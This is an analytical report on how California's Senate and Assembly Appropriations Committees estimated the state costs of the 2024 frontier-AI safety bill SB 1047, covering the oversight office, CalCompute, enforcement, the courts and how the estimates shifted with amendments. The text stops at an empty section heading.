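# The California Appropriations Committees' cost estimates for SB 1047 in 2024

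## How the committees cost a bill, and what SB 1047 asked the state to do

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the Legislature passed it, and the Governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill would have placed duties on the companies that build these models. It would also have given the state substantial new work, including running an office to oversee developers, creating a public computing cluster for AI research called CalCompute, and bringing a new kind of lawsuit through the Attorney General.

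Each house of the Legislature has an Appropriations Committee that reviews bills for their cost to the state. The Senate committee estimated the cost of SB 1047 in May 2024, and the Assembly committee did so in August. Legislators amended the bill in between, so the two sets of estimates cover different versions of it.

### How a bill reaches the suspense file

Policy committees hear a bill first and argue about whether it is a good idea. If Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal office, has marked the bill as "fiscal", it then goes to Appropriations, under a joint rule of the two houses that Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains. Most bills take this route, about 80% of them according to California Globe. Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate committee in 2024 and again in 2025, described its job to a crowded hearing room in August 2025: "This Committee does not look at policy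 issues. We look at fiscal issues." (The transcript is in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025); CalMatters is a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government.)

Committee staff estimate a bill's cost mainly by asking the agencies that would have to carry it out. They write up the answers in an analysis, which members receive before the bill's first hearing. The Senate analysis of SB 1047, available on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), cites the California Department of Technology (CDT), which would have housed the new office, for its figures on that office. It cites the Judicial Council, the courts' governing body, for the judgement that new jury instructions would cost the courts little.

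An agency knows its own workload better than anyone in the Capitol does, but it may also have a preference about whether to take on the work. CalMatters (2024) reported that the Department of Managed Health Care supplied the cost estimate for another Wiener bill the same summer, and that Lishaun Francis of the advocacy group Children Now accused the department of inflating it, presumably to kill the bill. This was only an accusation, and no witness made a similar one against CDT when the Senate committee heard SB 1047. Still, an agency's estimate is best read as the agency's own, even when a committee publishes it.

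A bill that costs more than a set amount goes onto the suspense file, a list of bills that the committee holds back and decides together at a single later hearing. Cheaper bills can go straight to the floor. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025-26 set the threshold at $50,000 in any fiscal year from private funds or from the General Fund, the state's main account, which holds general tax revenue. The threshold is $150,000 for special funds, which come from particular fees or penalties. The 2021-22 rules contain the same amounts, so these thresholds almost certainly applied in 2024.

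The Assembly's test is simpler. Under the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules*, a bill generally goes to the suspense file if it has a fiscal effect of $150,000 or more in any year, from any fund. California Globe gave the same figure in February 2024. The committee also generally holds bills whose main purpose is to create a commission, a task force or a study, whatever they cost.

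These thresholds are low for a state the size of California, and SB 1047 was always likely to exceed them, since CDT estimated its own costs in the millions of dollars. The fees that the bill would have charged developers made no difference because the Senate rules disregard offsetting revenue. A bill could in principle recover all its costs from industry and still go to suspense. The rules also count cost pressures, meaning spending that a bill makes likely later but does not itself require or fund.

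CalMatters (2025) called the suspense hearing the Legislature's "most secretive and fast-paced" hearing, at which the two chairs quickly dispose of expensive bills with little explanation, often more aggressively when the budget is bad. Anyone reconstructing a decision years later can usually find the analysis and the amendments, but no stated reason that connects them.

### The calendar and the votes

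Each committee took up SB 1047 twice, first at an ordinary hearing and then at a suspense hearing.

| | Senate | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Version costed | 30 April 2024 | 3 July 2024 |
| Date of main analysis | 3 May | 5 August |
| Ordinary hearing | 6 May (to suspense, 7-0) | 7 August (to suspense) |
| Suspense hearing | 16 May (out, as amended, 5-0) | 15 August (out, as amended, 11-3) |

The main analyses were written for the ordinary hearings, so both estimated the cost of the bill before the committee had amended it. This is easy to miss because the suspense hearing gets the press coverage. The Senate committee posts an addendum for the amended text, a short revised analysis that gives the amendments and the new fiscal impact. Caballero promised that the addenda of 16 May would be available within about an hour of the hearing's end.

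The figures received very little scrutiny at the ordinary Senate hearing on 6 May. SB 1047 was one of 99 measures on the agenda, 96 of them candidates for the suspense file, and Wiener had waived presenting it. Caballero asked witnesses to keep to the fiscal aspects of each bill. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), the only person who spoke on SB 1047 was a representative of the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, who supported it in a single sentence. The bill moved to the suspense file without objection.

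The Department of Finance, the Governor's budget office, was also absent. The committee's rules allow it to testify on any bill, and it is the part of the administration best placed to question another agency's estimate. Caballero announced that the department had no file on any of the day's measures and would not send anyone, so it did not publicly challenge CDT's numbers at the hearing.

The committee heard no testimony on 16 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2024) is headed "for vote only" and says that authors need not attend. Caballero read through the bills in alphabetical order of author, naming only those that would get a vote. The committee held the rest in committee, including SB 970, another bill on artificial intelligence. When she reached SB 1047, she said in one line that the amendment deleted specified provisions about the new oversight office, then called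 the roll. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) records the vote as 5-0, so two of the seven members did not vote.

The Assembly committee followed the same two steps in August, with eight days between its hearings compared with ten in the Senate. It voted 11-3, a more divided vote than the Senate committee's. The Assembly rules limit discussion at an ordinary hearing to a bill's fiscal impact, but they also state that the committee "considers all of a bill's effects and implications". This gives its members more room to act on grounds other than money than Senate committee members have, going by Caballero's description of that committee.

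The state was short of money that year. Caballero opened the suspense hearing of 16 May by warning that the next couple of years would be difficult, and that the Legislature would have to make hard decisions while "living within our means". She also thanked colleagues who had worked to bring down the cost of bills they cared about, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). Staff noted in the SB 1047 analysis that the Governor's budget for 2024-25 proposed $83.1 million a year from the General Fund to make up for falling revenue in the fund that pays for trial courts.

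### What developers had to do

Most of the state's work came from the duties the bill placed on developers of a "covered model". In April, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or one of similar ability; by July, the training also had to cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to certify compliance every year and report safety incidents to the state. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to check which customers intended to train a covered model.

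### The state's duties in the version of 30 April

The version of the bill that the Senate committee costed would have created a Frontier Model Division inside CDT to receive the certifications and reports. The Division would have published summaries of the certifications and anonymised accounts of safety incidents. It would also have issued guidance and standards, set up an optional accreditation scheme, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and drafted model jury instructions for the Judicial Council to consider. It would have had to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when an AI emergency might justify a formal proclamation. Some of this work is clerical, but much of it requires people who understand frontier AI well enough to write standards for the companies building it. CDT told the Senate committee that it would need a special recruitment strategy to find and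 keep such people.

The bill allowed the Division to charge fees, including one for filing a certification, sufficient to cover its reasonable costs. The money would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund within the General Fund, and the Division could have spent it only after the Legislature appropriated it. Fees might eventually have covered the Division's costs, but probably not at the start. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in May 2024 that models of the covered size did "not yet publicly exist". The Division would have needed other money to hire staff before it had anyone to charge, and CDT assigned its costs to the General Fund.

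The bill also made CDT responsible for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to support research into the safe deployment of large AI models and widen access to computing. The department had to commission consultants from national laboratories, universities, and professional or private-sector bodies to create it. The state would fully own and host the platform, and staff would run it and train its users. CDT could use private donations, grants and local funds to help pay for it, in addition to any money from the annual budget.

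The bill did not set the size of the cluster. The consultants were to recommend its scope and estimate the cost of supporting such platforms, among other things. CDT could therefore estimate the cost of the people who would plan CalCompute, but not the cost of the machines, because it had no specification for them.

The Attorney General, who heads the California Department of Justice (DOJ), would have enforced the bill and could have brought civil actions against violators. Those cases would have taken up court time. The bill also required developers to sign their certifications under penalty of perjury, a felony, and convictions could have added to county jail costs.

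### The state's duties in the version of 3 July

By the time the Assembly Appropriations Committee costed the bill, amendments had moved the oversight office, the Frontier Model Division, to CDT's parent agency, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). A new Board of Frontier Models, independent of CDT, would supervise it directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed this restructuring in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, seven weeks before the date of the Assembly Appropriations analysis. The Governor would appoint three of the board's five members, from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. The Governor could also appoint an executive director.

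The Division kept its fees and its special fund, but it now also had to issue regulations updating the definition of "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The text that a Senate policy committee considered in April had required only guidance on technical thresholds by July 2026 and a review at least every 24 months. The new regulations could raise or lower the computing threshold, but not the $100 million floor, which stayed in the statute. Yearly rulemaking on such a fast-changing technical question would still have been permanent work for specialists, and it would have determined which companies the law covered.

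Audits were also new. From 1 January 2028, each developer had to retain a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance. Developers were responsible for the audits themselves, while the June text required the state to set up an accreditation process for the auditors, a compulsory counterpart to the spring's optional scheme.

The July version also allowed the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles workplace complaints, to bring civil actions, as the Attorney General already could. Employees who believed their company was breaking the law could take their information to either official. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had mentioned only the Attorney General in June, so the Labor Commissioner's role was barely a month old when the Assembly's staff estimated its cost. CalCompute remained with CDT and its consultants, as in April.

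## What the two committees estimated, item by item

In May 2024, Senate staff estimated that SB 1047 would cost CDT more than $7 million upfront and more than $9 million a year after that. By August, Assembly staff had separate estimates for the two main parts of the bill: $5 million to $10 million a year for the oversight office and its board, and about $7.5 million a year for CalCompute. Both analyses also list costs without amounts. The table shows every item in their fiscal sections, as they appear on CalMatters' page for the bill.

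| Item | Senate, 3 May | Assembly, 5 August | Fund | Who supplied the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight office | Part of a CDT total: over $7 million one-time, over $9 million a year ongoing | $5 million to $10 million a year, ongoing | General Fund | CDT (Senate), GovOps (Assembly) |
| CalCompute | Part of the same CDT total | $7.508 million in the first year, $7.4 million in later years | General Fund | CDT |
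| DOJ enforcement | No entry | Unknown; possibly high hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars a year | General Fund | No agency named |
| Labor Commissioner | No entry (no power to sue in this version) | Unknown | Labor and Enforcement Compliance Fund | No agency named |
| Court time | Unknown | Unknown | Trial Court Trust Fund, General Fund | No agency named |
| Jury instructions | Minor and absorbable | Minor and absorbable | Existing court budget | Judicial Council |
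| County jails | Potentially hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | No entry | Local funds, General Fund | No agency named |

Neither committee tied its figures to a fiscal year. Senate staff referred only to one-time and ongoing costs, and Assembly staff referred to the "first year of implementation" and the years after it. The bill was not an urgency measure, so it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, halfway through the state's fiscal year. The first budget to include these costs might have covered only six months of them.

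### The oversight office

CDT gave the Senate committee a single estimate for the Frontier Model Division and CalCompute together. It wanted 26 positions, of which two were temporary programme and project managers to design and set up the new operation and 24 were permanent staff to run it. CDT also wanted money for short-term outside consultants, but had not yet defined the scope of their contracts. It did not divide the positions between the Division and CalCompute, or the money between salaries and consultants.

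The Assembly's estimate for the Division and its new board, $5 million to $10 million, came from GovOps. GovOps did not give a number of staff or a separate start-up cost, and it did not explain why the range was so wide, which suggests that it had not yet decided what sort of office to build. Assembly staff added that GovOps would probably have the same trouble hiring AI specialists as CDT, with "additional cost pressures", so the cost might have exceeded $10 million.

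Neither committee stated how many developers it expected the law to cover. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Wiener described them as "a very small handful". Staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote in June that the most advanced models at the time used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. The office might therefore have had almost no certifications to review when it opened. It would still have needed people to write guidance and regulations, which takes about as long for three companies as for thirty. The number of developers probably mattered less to the cost of the office than to the fees it could collect.

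### CalCompute

The CalCompute estimate in the Assembly analysis is the most detailed in either document. In the first year, CDT expected to spend $6 million on outside consultants, $1 million on training state employees in generative AI, and $508,000 on two temporary staff. In each later year, it expected to spend $3.7 million on 16 additional positions, $3 million on consultants, and $700,000 on training. Consultants account for about 80% of the cost in the first year and about 40% in later years.

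CDT attributed the heavy use of consultants to the labour market. It told the committee that private employers often pay AI specialists two or three times a public salary and can add bonuses, equity and stock options. It warned that its spending on consultants could rise further if the state did not fund enough training for its own employees. This explanation is fair but partial, because the bill required CDT to commission consultants to create CalCompute. The department would have had to pay for some consultants even if it could hire staff easily.

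All of this money is for staff, consultants and training, although Assembly staff described it as the cost "to establish and operate CalCompute". The estimates include nothing for chips, electricity, a building or rented cloud capacity. In May, CDT had more modestly said it would begin to "define, scope, and implement initial stages" of the cluster. Both estimates are best read as the cost of a team to plan CalCompute, and $7.4 million a year as a minimum for a cluster in operation.

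The cost of the hardware could have varied enormously because the bill did not specify how large CalCompute should be. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a Washington Post report from March 2024 that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all of its work.

CDT's estimate may also have assumed a role in CalCompute that the department would not keep. In June, Wiener had agreed to keep working with the Assembly privacy committee on placing CalCompute in California's university system, according to that committee's analysis on CalMatters' bill page. The July text still assigned the project to CDT, so Assembly staff estimated its cost under CDT.

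### Enforcement by DOJ and the Labor Commissioner

The Senate analysis has no estimate for DOJ, although the April bill already gave the Attorney General the power to sue. Staff plainly expected lawsuits, since they discussed the court time lawsuits would take. Anyone comparing the two totals should therefore treat the omitted DOJ cost as unknown.

Assembly staff described enforcement costs as "unknown but potentially significant" and wrote that DOJ's might run from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars a year. They did not say how many investigations, lawsuits or lawyers they had assumed, or attribute the range to DOJ. They noted only that the actual cost would depend on the number of violations, the number of cases that followed and the work each case required. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the 2025 successor bill, described DOJ's costs as "likely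 in the low millions of dollars annually", which weakly supports the range, though SB 53 was a different bill.

Neither committee gave even an approximate cost for the Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced the parts of the bill that overlapped with the Labor Code.

### Courts, juries and jails

Neither committee estimated a total for court time, but Senate staff put the cost of running a courtroom at about $8,300 per eight-hour day. Staff considered 50 hours of court time enough to make the cost "significant". That is about $52,000, just over the committee's $50,000 suspense threshold, and one contested lawsuit against a large AI company could easily take longer. Because developers would have signed their certifications under penalty of perjury, staff also gave the example of four two-day perjury trials a year, which would cost the courts $66,400. The state does not fund trial courts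 according to their workload, so extra cases might have led to delays before they led to extra spending.

Assembly staff used the same reasoning but gave no unit costs, and they added whistleblower cases to the courts' likely workload. They also mentioned $37.3 million a year in the 2024-25 budget to offset falling revenue in the Trial Court Trust Fund. The Governor had earlier proposed $83.1 million for this purpose. Both sums are background on court funding, not costs of SB 1047, and each is far larger than the bill's actual costs.

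The Judicial Council expected to absorb the cost of reviewing the Division's proposed jury instructions. The bill let the council use its normal procedure, in which an advisory committee reviews a proposal and the public comments before the council votes.

The jail estimate is the least convincing number in the Senate analysis. Staff put the potential cost to counties in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but their own example, one perjury conviction a year with a three-year sentence, comes to $87,000, based on about $29,000 a year to keep one person in county jail. Reaching $200,000 would take about three such convictions every year. Only a handful of companies would have filed the annual certification, which a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign.

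Counties would have paid for this themselves. California must normally reimburse local governments for duties it imposes on them, but not for the cost of new crimes. Senate staff also listed the General Fund because the state has, since 2011, given counties money to relieve crowded jails.

### What could have offset the costs

Developers' fees, which could not exceed the Division's reasonable costs, were the most promising source of money. Neither committee estimated how much the fees would raise, and Assembly staff left them out of the fiscal section. For example, if five developers had split GovOps's $5 million to $10 million equally, each would have paid $1 million to $2 million a year. That is 1% to 2% of the $100 million a developer would have spent on computing to train one covered model. But the fees could pay only for administering the Division's part of the bill, so CalCompute, DOJ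 and the courts would still have needed other money.

Civil penalties could have been large. In the version the Senate Judiciary Committee heard in April, a court could impose up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. By July the percentages applied to the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, so one maximum penalty could have matched the top of GovOps's range for a year. The Attorney General could also have recovered legal fees and costs. Neither committee counted any of this money, rightly, because penalties applied only to violations from 2026 onwards and developers who obeyed the law would have paid none.

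The only offset in the Assembly's fiscal section is outside funding. Staff wrote that donations, grants and local funds might reduce the General Fund cost of CalCompute "by an unknown amount". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, supported the bill but disliked its provision for private donations. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it acknowledged that public money might be short but warned that donations would probably come from "the very Big Tech companies" the bill was meant to regulate, and that relying on them "can implicitly facilitate regulatory capture". A cluster that depended on the companies' money might come to serve their interests, and so might later regulation. The institute asked for limits on who could donate and how much say donors would have, and for public funds to take priority wherever possible.

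The committee's staff shared some of this concern and suggested that Wiener add transparency and accountability measures to keep industry from co-opting the project. The provision was still in the bill in July. Each donated dollar would have saved the General Fund a dollar but given donors a little more influence, so following the institute's advice would probably have made CalCompute more expensive for the state.

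### Adding up the first year

The Assembly figures allow a simple sum for the first year:

- **GovOps, for the Division and the Board:** $5 million to $10 million
- **CDT, for CalCompute:** $508,000 + $6 million + $1 million = $7.508 million
- **Total of the stated figures:** $12.508 million to $17.508 million, all from the General Fund

This assumes that GovOps would have spent at its ongoing rate from the start, because it gave no separate first-year figure. The same sum for the second year is $12.4 million to $17.4 million.

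Several items stay outside the total because they have no usable amount:

- DOJ enforcement, for which staff gave only a verbal range
- the Labor Commissioner's enforcement work
- court time
- any hardware for CalCompute
- income from fees, penalties and donations, which would reduce the net cost

In short, the Assembly committee estimated costs of $12.5 million to $17.5 million in the first year, plus enforcement and court costs, before any offsets.

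The Senate figures are harder to add because it is unclear whether the ongoing costs would have started during the set-up year or after it. If they started after it, the first year would have cost over $7 million and the second over $9 million, compared with over $16 million in the first year if they started immediately. The later start is more likely because CDT's August estimate for CalCompute follows that pattern, with two temporary staff in the set-up year and then a larger permanent team. These totals exclude DOJ, court and possible jail costs. Adding the Senate's total to the Assembly's would count CalCompute and the oversight office twice.

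### Why the two sets of figures differ

Most of the increase is in the oversight office. The instructions for CalCompute hardly changed between April and July, and CDT's estimate for it apparently hardly changed either. In May, CDT estimated that it would need two temporary managers and over $7 million to set up the Division and CalCompute together. In August, it estimated two temporary staff and $7.5 million for CalCompute alone, so nearly all of the set-up money in the May estimate was probably for CalCompute.

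The ongoing costs support the same conclusion. CDT's estimate fell from 24 positions and over $9 million a year to 16 positions and $7.4 million after the Division left CDT. If CDT did not change its estimate for CalCompute in between, it had allowed about eight positions and a little over $1.6 million a year for the Division. GovOps's estimate for the Division and the Board is roughly three to six times that amount.

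The July bill required more of the office in some respects. The office had to support a board and issue regulations every year, and it could no longer share staff and management with the CalCompute team. But the Senate committee had deleted several of the Division's responsibilities in May, so GovOps's estimate also left out some of the earlier duties. The analyses don't show how much of the increase came from the new duties and how much from asking a different agency.

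GovOps may also have included the cost of at least one duty that was no longer in the bill. Amendments that the Assembly Judiciary Committee described on 2 July replaced the accreditation of auditors with guidance on how to audit well. The Appropriations analysis of 5 August still lists an accreditation process among the Division's tasks. If GovOps worked from the same description, its estimate was somewhat too high for the version of the bill before the committee.

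The Labor Commissioner has a new entry because the amendments gave that office a role. The amendments don't explain the new entry for DOJ, since the Attorney General could sue under both versions, or why the jail costs disappeared. The July bill still required certification under penalty of perjury, and Assembly staff still marked it as imposing a local mandate, but they gave no estimate for jails. Omitting one was probably more sensible, since so few executives would ever have signed a certification.

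## What the amendments removed, moved and left unfunded

The Senate committee's May amendments to SB 1047 were small. The Assembly committee's August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, gave part of its work to the Attorney General and reduced CalCompute to a plan. Staff never estimated how much money either set of amendments would save.

### The May amendments

The Senate committee's addendum does not name the provisions that the committee deleted on 16 May. The texts of 30 April and 16 May, both on CalMatters' page for the bill, show that the Division lost three duties:

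- holding confidential forums where developers could share ways of managing risk without breaking antitrust law
- advising the Legislature on AI bills when asked
- monitoring the safety risks of AI development and the workings of the market for AI models

The Division kept its fees, guidance, accreditation scheme and incident reports. It also gained the small task of reviewing its guidance on AI emergencies at least every two years. The amendments did not change CalCompute.

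The addendum also includes a revised fiscal impact that is less informative than the original. Staff kept the opening statement that CDT "indicates significant one-time costs and ongoing costs" but cut the dollar figures and staffing numbers that followed. The entries for the courts, the Judicial Council and county jails stayed the same in substance.

Nothing in the addendum suggests that CDT had produced a new estimate. The deleted duties were among the Division's vaguest, with no deadlines or required publications, so cutting them probably saved little. If CDT had allowed about $1.6 million a year for the whole Division, as its later CalCompute estimate implies, the cuts saved only part of that. The original figures are still the best estimate for the version the Senate passed, though they are probably slightly too high.

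### The August amendments

The Assembly committee adopted the amendments on 15 August, and they appeared in print on 19 August. The table compares the July and August texts. Its last column comes from the Assembly floor analyses, which staff write for members before the whole house votes.

| Item | Text of 3 July | Text of 19 August | Last Assembly estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | In GovOps, under the Board | Removed | No entry |
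| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine members | Unknown but potentially significant (GovOps) |
| Regulations | Issued by the Division | Issued by GovOps, with the Board's approval | Included with the Board |
| Compliance documents | Certifications to the Division, under penalty of perjury | Statements to the Attorney General, with no perjury provision | Unknown but potentially significant (DOJ, including lawsuits) |
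| Incident reports | To the Division | To the Attorney General | No entry |
| Fees and special fund | Division could charge developers | Removed | No entry |
| Labor Commissioner | Could sue | Receives whistleblower reports | Unknown |
| Jury instructions | Drafted by the Division | Removed | No entry |
| CalCompute | CDT to create a cluster | GovOps consortium to write a framework | Potentially significant cost pressure (GovOps) |

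Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the Division's "three most important responsibilities" had moved to GovOps: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. These duties probably needed AI specialists more than any others. The last had also grown, because the Division would only have issued guidance for auditors, whereas GovOps had to write binding regulations. The floor analyses list no replacement for the Division's public summaries of certifications or its anonymised incident reports.

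GovOps therefore lost much of the routine work but kept most of the expert work, so its costs probably fell by less than the removal of a whole office suggests. Its earlier estimate did not separate the Division's costs from the Board's, so there is no way to subtract the Division's share.

Dropping the penalty of perjury had a small effect. It removed the new crime and the basis for the Senate's estimates of jail costs and perjury trials. The bill also no longer imposed a "state-mandated local program", the legal term for new duties or costs that the state places on local government. Most of the saving would have gone to counties, whose costs the state would not have reimbursed.

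The loss of the fees may have mattered more. If, for example, the Division had cost $7 million a year, developers' fees under the July text might eventually have covered all of it. The August text had no fees, so if GovOps could do the reduced work for $3 million a year, the General Fund would have had to pay all of it. The amendments could therefore have lowered the total cost of oversight while raising the cost to taxpayers. The official estimates would not show this because they left out the fees.

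The effect on DOJ is harder to judge. The Attorney General would now receive compliance statements, incident reports, and redacted copies of safety protocols and audit reports. The Attorney General could also seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report. Audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the July text. But Calvin wrote that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, which would probably have meant fewer lawsuits.

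### The last estimates before the votes

Assembly staff wrote separate floor analyses for the texts of 19 August and 22 August, with the same fiscal comments in both. They described GovOps's costs as "unknown but potentially significant" and used the same phrase for DOJ's costs, which they had earlier put at high hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars a year. They still listed court costs as unknown. The Labor Commissioner's entry is missing words and refers to costs "of an unknown but amount".

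The only dollar amount left was $37.3 million of background funding for the trial courts. The agencies had little time to work out new figures because the Assembly voted on 28 August, thirteen days after the committee adopted the amendments. "Unknown" is best read literally, not as a sign that the costs had become small.

The Senate floor analysis of 28 August is later but less reliable. Senate staff prepared it for the next day's vote on whether to accept the Assembly's changes, and they described the amended bill correctly. In the fiscal section, however, they repeated the old estimates:

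- $5 million to $10 million a year for GovOps to run the Board and a Division that no longer existed
- CDT's costs for CalCompute, which was no longer CDT's project
- hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to jail people for perjury, although staff had marked the bill "Local: No"

Staff repeated these estimates in October, after the veto, but the figures are for the May and July versions of the bill.

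### Where the cost of incident reports went

Incident reporting is an example of work that could remain after its cost dropped out of the estimates. The April text required a developer to report a safety incident to the Division within 72 hours of learning of it, and the Division to publish an anonymised version. The cost was somewhere in CDT's total and, after the Division moved, presumably in GovOps's range.

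The August text kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports but sent them to the Attorney General, which moved the work of handling them from GovOps to DOJ. The DOJ entry in the floor analyses covers only reviewing statements of compliance and bringing lawsuits, so it leaves out the cost of handling incident reports.

People would still have had to receive the reports, judge how serious they were and decide whether to investigate. The best available guide to the cost is the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill as it stood on 17 July 2025. DOJ expected to spend about $1.1 million in 2025-26 and $2 million a year after that on external consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. It told the committee that it could not absorb the cost and would need an appropriation.

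The duties were similar, but under that version of SB 53, DOJ would also have had to accept reports from the public and publish an annual summary of incidents, whistleblower reports and audits. It would not have received the annual compliance statements that SB 1047 required. The $2 million also covers investigations and enforcement, so it is too high for incident reports alone. It is a reasonable rough figure for all of DOJ's work under the August version of SB 1047, and it falls within the range that Assembly staff had dropped.

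The SB 53 analysis also puts the cost of a courtroom at about $1,000 an hour, close to the $8,300 per eight-hour day that Senate staff used in 2024. It describes the Labor Commissioner's costs as "unknown but potentially significant", which is probably the wording intended for the incomplete SB 1047 entry.

### CalCompute becomes a plan

The August text set up a consortium in GovOps to write a framework for creating a computing cluster, instead of having CDT create one. It required GovOps to send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2026. The official digest of the August text places the consortium in GovOps, although Calvin wrote that CalCompute was moving to the University of California. At most, the university might have hosted a cluster later.

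The August provisions would take effect only if the Legislature later funded them in a budget. The April and June texts already contained this condition, although neither Appropriations Committee mentioned it in its main analysis. The roughly $7.5 million a year that CDT estimated for CalCompute was therefore always optional, because the Legislature could have passed SB 1047 and left CalCompute out of the budget.

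Assembly staff mentioned the condition in their August floor analyses and described the consortium as a "cost pressure" on GovOps. They gave no amount, but the 2025 analysis of SB 53, which included a nearly identical consortium, gives one. GovOps estimated a total of $2.5 million for expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff. It could not break the figure down and expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was short. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations gave a range from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars. Members' expenses would have added thousands of dollars, or perhaps tens of thousands.

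CDT's 2024 estimate for CalCompute comes to $14.9 million over two years, so the consortium would have cost about a sixth as much. Much of the difference would only be postponed, because under SB 53 the consortium would dissolve after delivering its report, leaving the state with a plan but no cluster. SB 53 told the consortium to try to place CalCompute within the University of California. Staff warned that if the university had to operate it, the state would face "unknown but potentially significant" cost pressure, which private donations might partly offset. As in 2024, nobody had estimated the cost of the machines.

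### A rough cost for the amended bill

DOJ expected another 2025 bill, SB 69, to cost $3.8 million in 2025-26 and $7 million a year afterwards, for 28 positions and outside experts, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The bill would have required DOJ to build its own AI expertise by designating a team, recruiting or training specialists, working with universities and other agencies, and reporting to the Legislature each year. It gave DOJ no incident reports to review and no new law to enforce, and the 28 positions were spread across several divisions, including criminal law and public rights. SB 69 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of SB 1047, and SB 53 is a much closer comparison.

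Both DOJ estimates work out to $250,000 per position, including consultants. At that rate, GovOps's $5 million to $10 million would have paid for 20 to 40 people to staff the Division and the Board. The top of that range looks high, because even 20 people is a lot for a law that would initially have covered only a handful of companies, and DOJ thought eight people were enough for its work under SB 53.

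These figures allow a rough comparison of the two versions of SB 1047 in an ordinary year after the first:

| | July version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| GovOps | $5 million to $10 million | Unknown; probably no more than $5 million to $10 million |
| DOJ, using the SB 53 estimate | About $2 million | About $2 million |
| CalCompute, if funded | $7.4 million | Nothing after the consortium's one-time $2.5 million |
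| Total | $14.4 million to $19.4 million | Probably no more than $7 million to $12 million |

The table uses the same DOJ figure for both versions, which is a simplification because the August text gave DOJ more reports to handle. It also leaves out the courts, the Labor Commissioner and the fees in the July version. The whole difference between the totals comes from CalCompute, which the Legislature never had to fund. GovOps's costs probably fell too, but there is no good basis for estimating the drop.

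### CalCompute since 2025

SB 53 became law in 2025 and revived the CalCompute consortium, whose framework report is due by 1 January 2027. A month before the deadline, the consortium was still preparing a statewide assessment of AI computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). SB 1047 had assigned similar tasks to CDT's consultants, including a survey of the state's existing computing capability, so the assessment is probably part of the report or preparation for it.

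It is unclear whether CalCompute had received any state money by then. Under the version of SB 53 that Assembly staff analysed, the CalCompute provisions would take effect only once the Legislature appropriated money for them, so an active consortium is some evidence that it had. But the researchers could also have started with money from universities or private donors.

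## Whether cost drove the amendments

Cost is a plausible reason for the cut to CalCompute and may have contributed to the removal of the Frontier Model Division, but it explains very little else in the amendments to SB 1047. Saving money is an obvious possible motive because both sets of amendments came out of committees that review spending, in a year when the state was short of money. However, no amendment clearly meets all three conditions that would support that motive: it lowered a cost that the committee's analysis had named, someone gave cost as the reason, and no other reason explains it just as well.

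The table covers the main amendments. The stated reasons come from Calvin's overview of the August changes. Several of the alternative reasons come from a letter that Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude AI models, sent to the chair of the Assembly committee on 23 July.

| Amendment | Effect on the costs in the analyses | Stated reason | Other likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the Division's duties deleted (May) | Small saving within CDT's total | None | Opponents disliked the Division's broad remit |
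| Division removed | Saving of unknown size for GovOps | "Excessive institutional overhead" | Anthropic asked for it |
| CalCompute reduced to a plan | Removed about $7.5 million a year | Support for open-source and academic research | Wiener was already discussing a university home for it |
| Penalty of perjury dropped | Removed small jail and court costs | No new criminal liability | Anthropic asked for it |
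| Civil penalties limited to harm or imminent risk | Probably fewer lawsuits | Worries about premature enforcement | Anthropic asked for something similar |
| "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" | None | Developers cannot foresee every harm | Anthropic had criticised the old standard |
| Binding rules for auditors, larger Board | Probably an increase | Better audits, more expertise | None needed |

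### The evidence for cost

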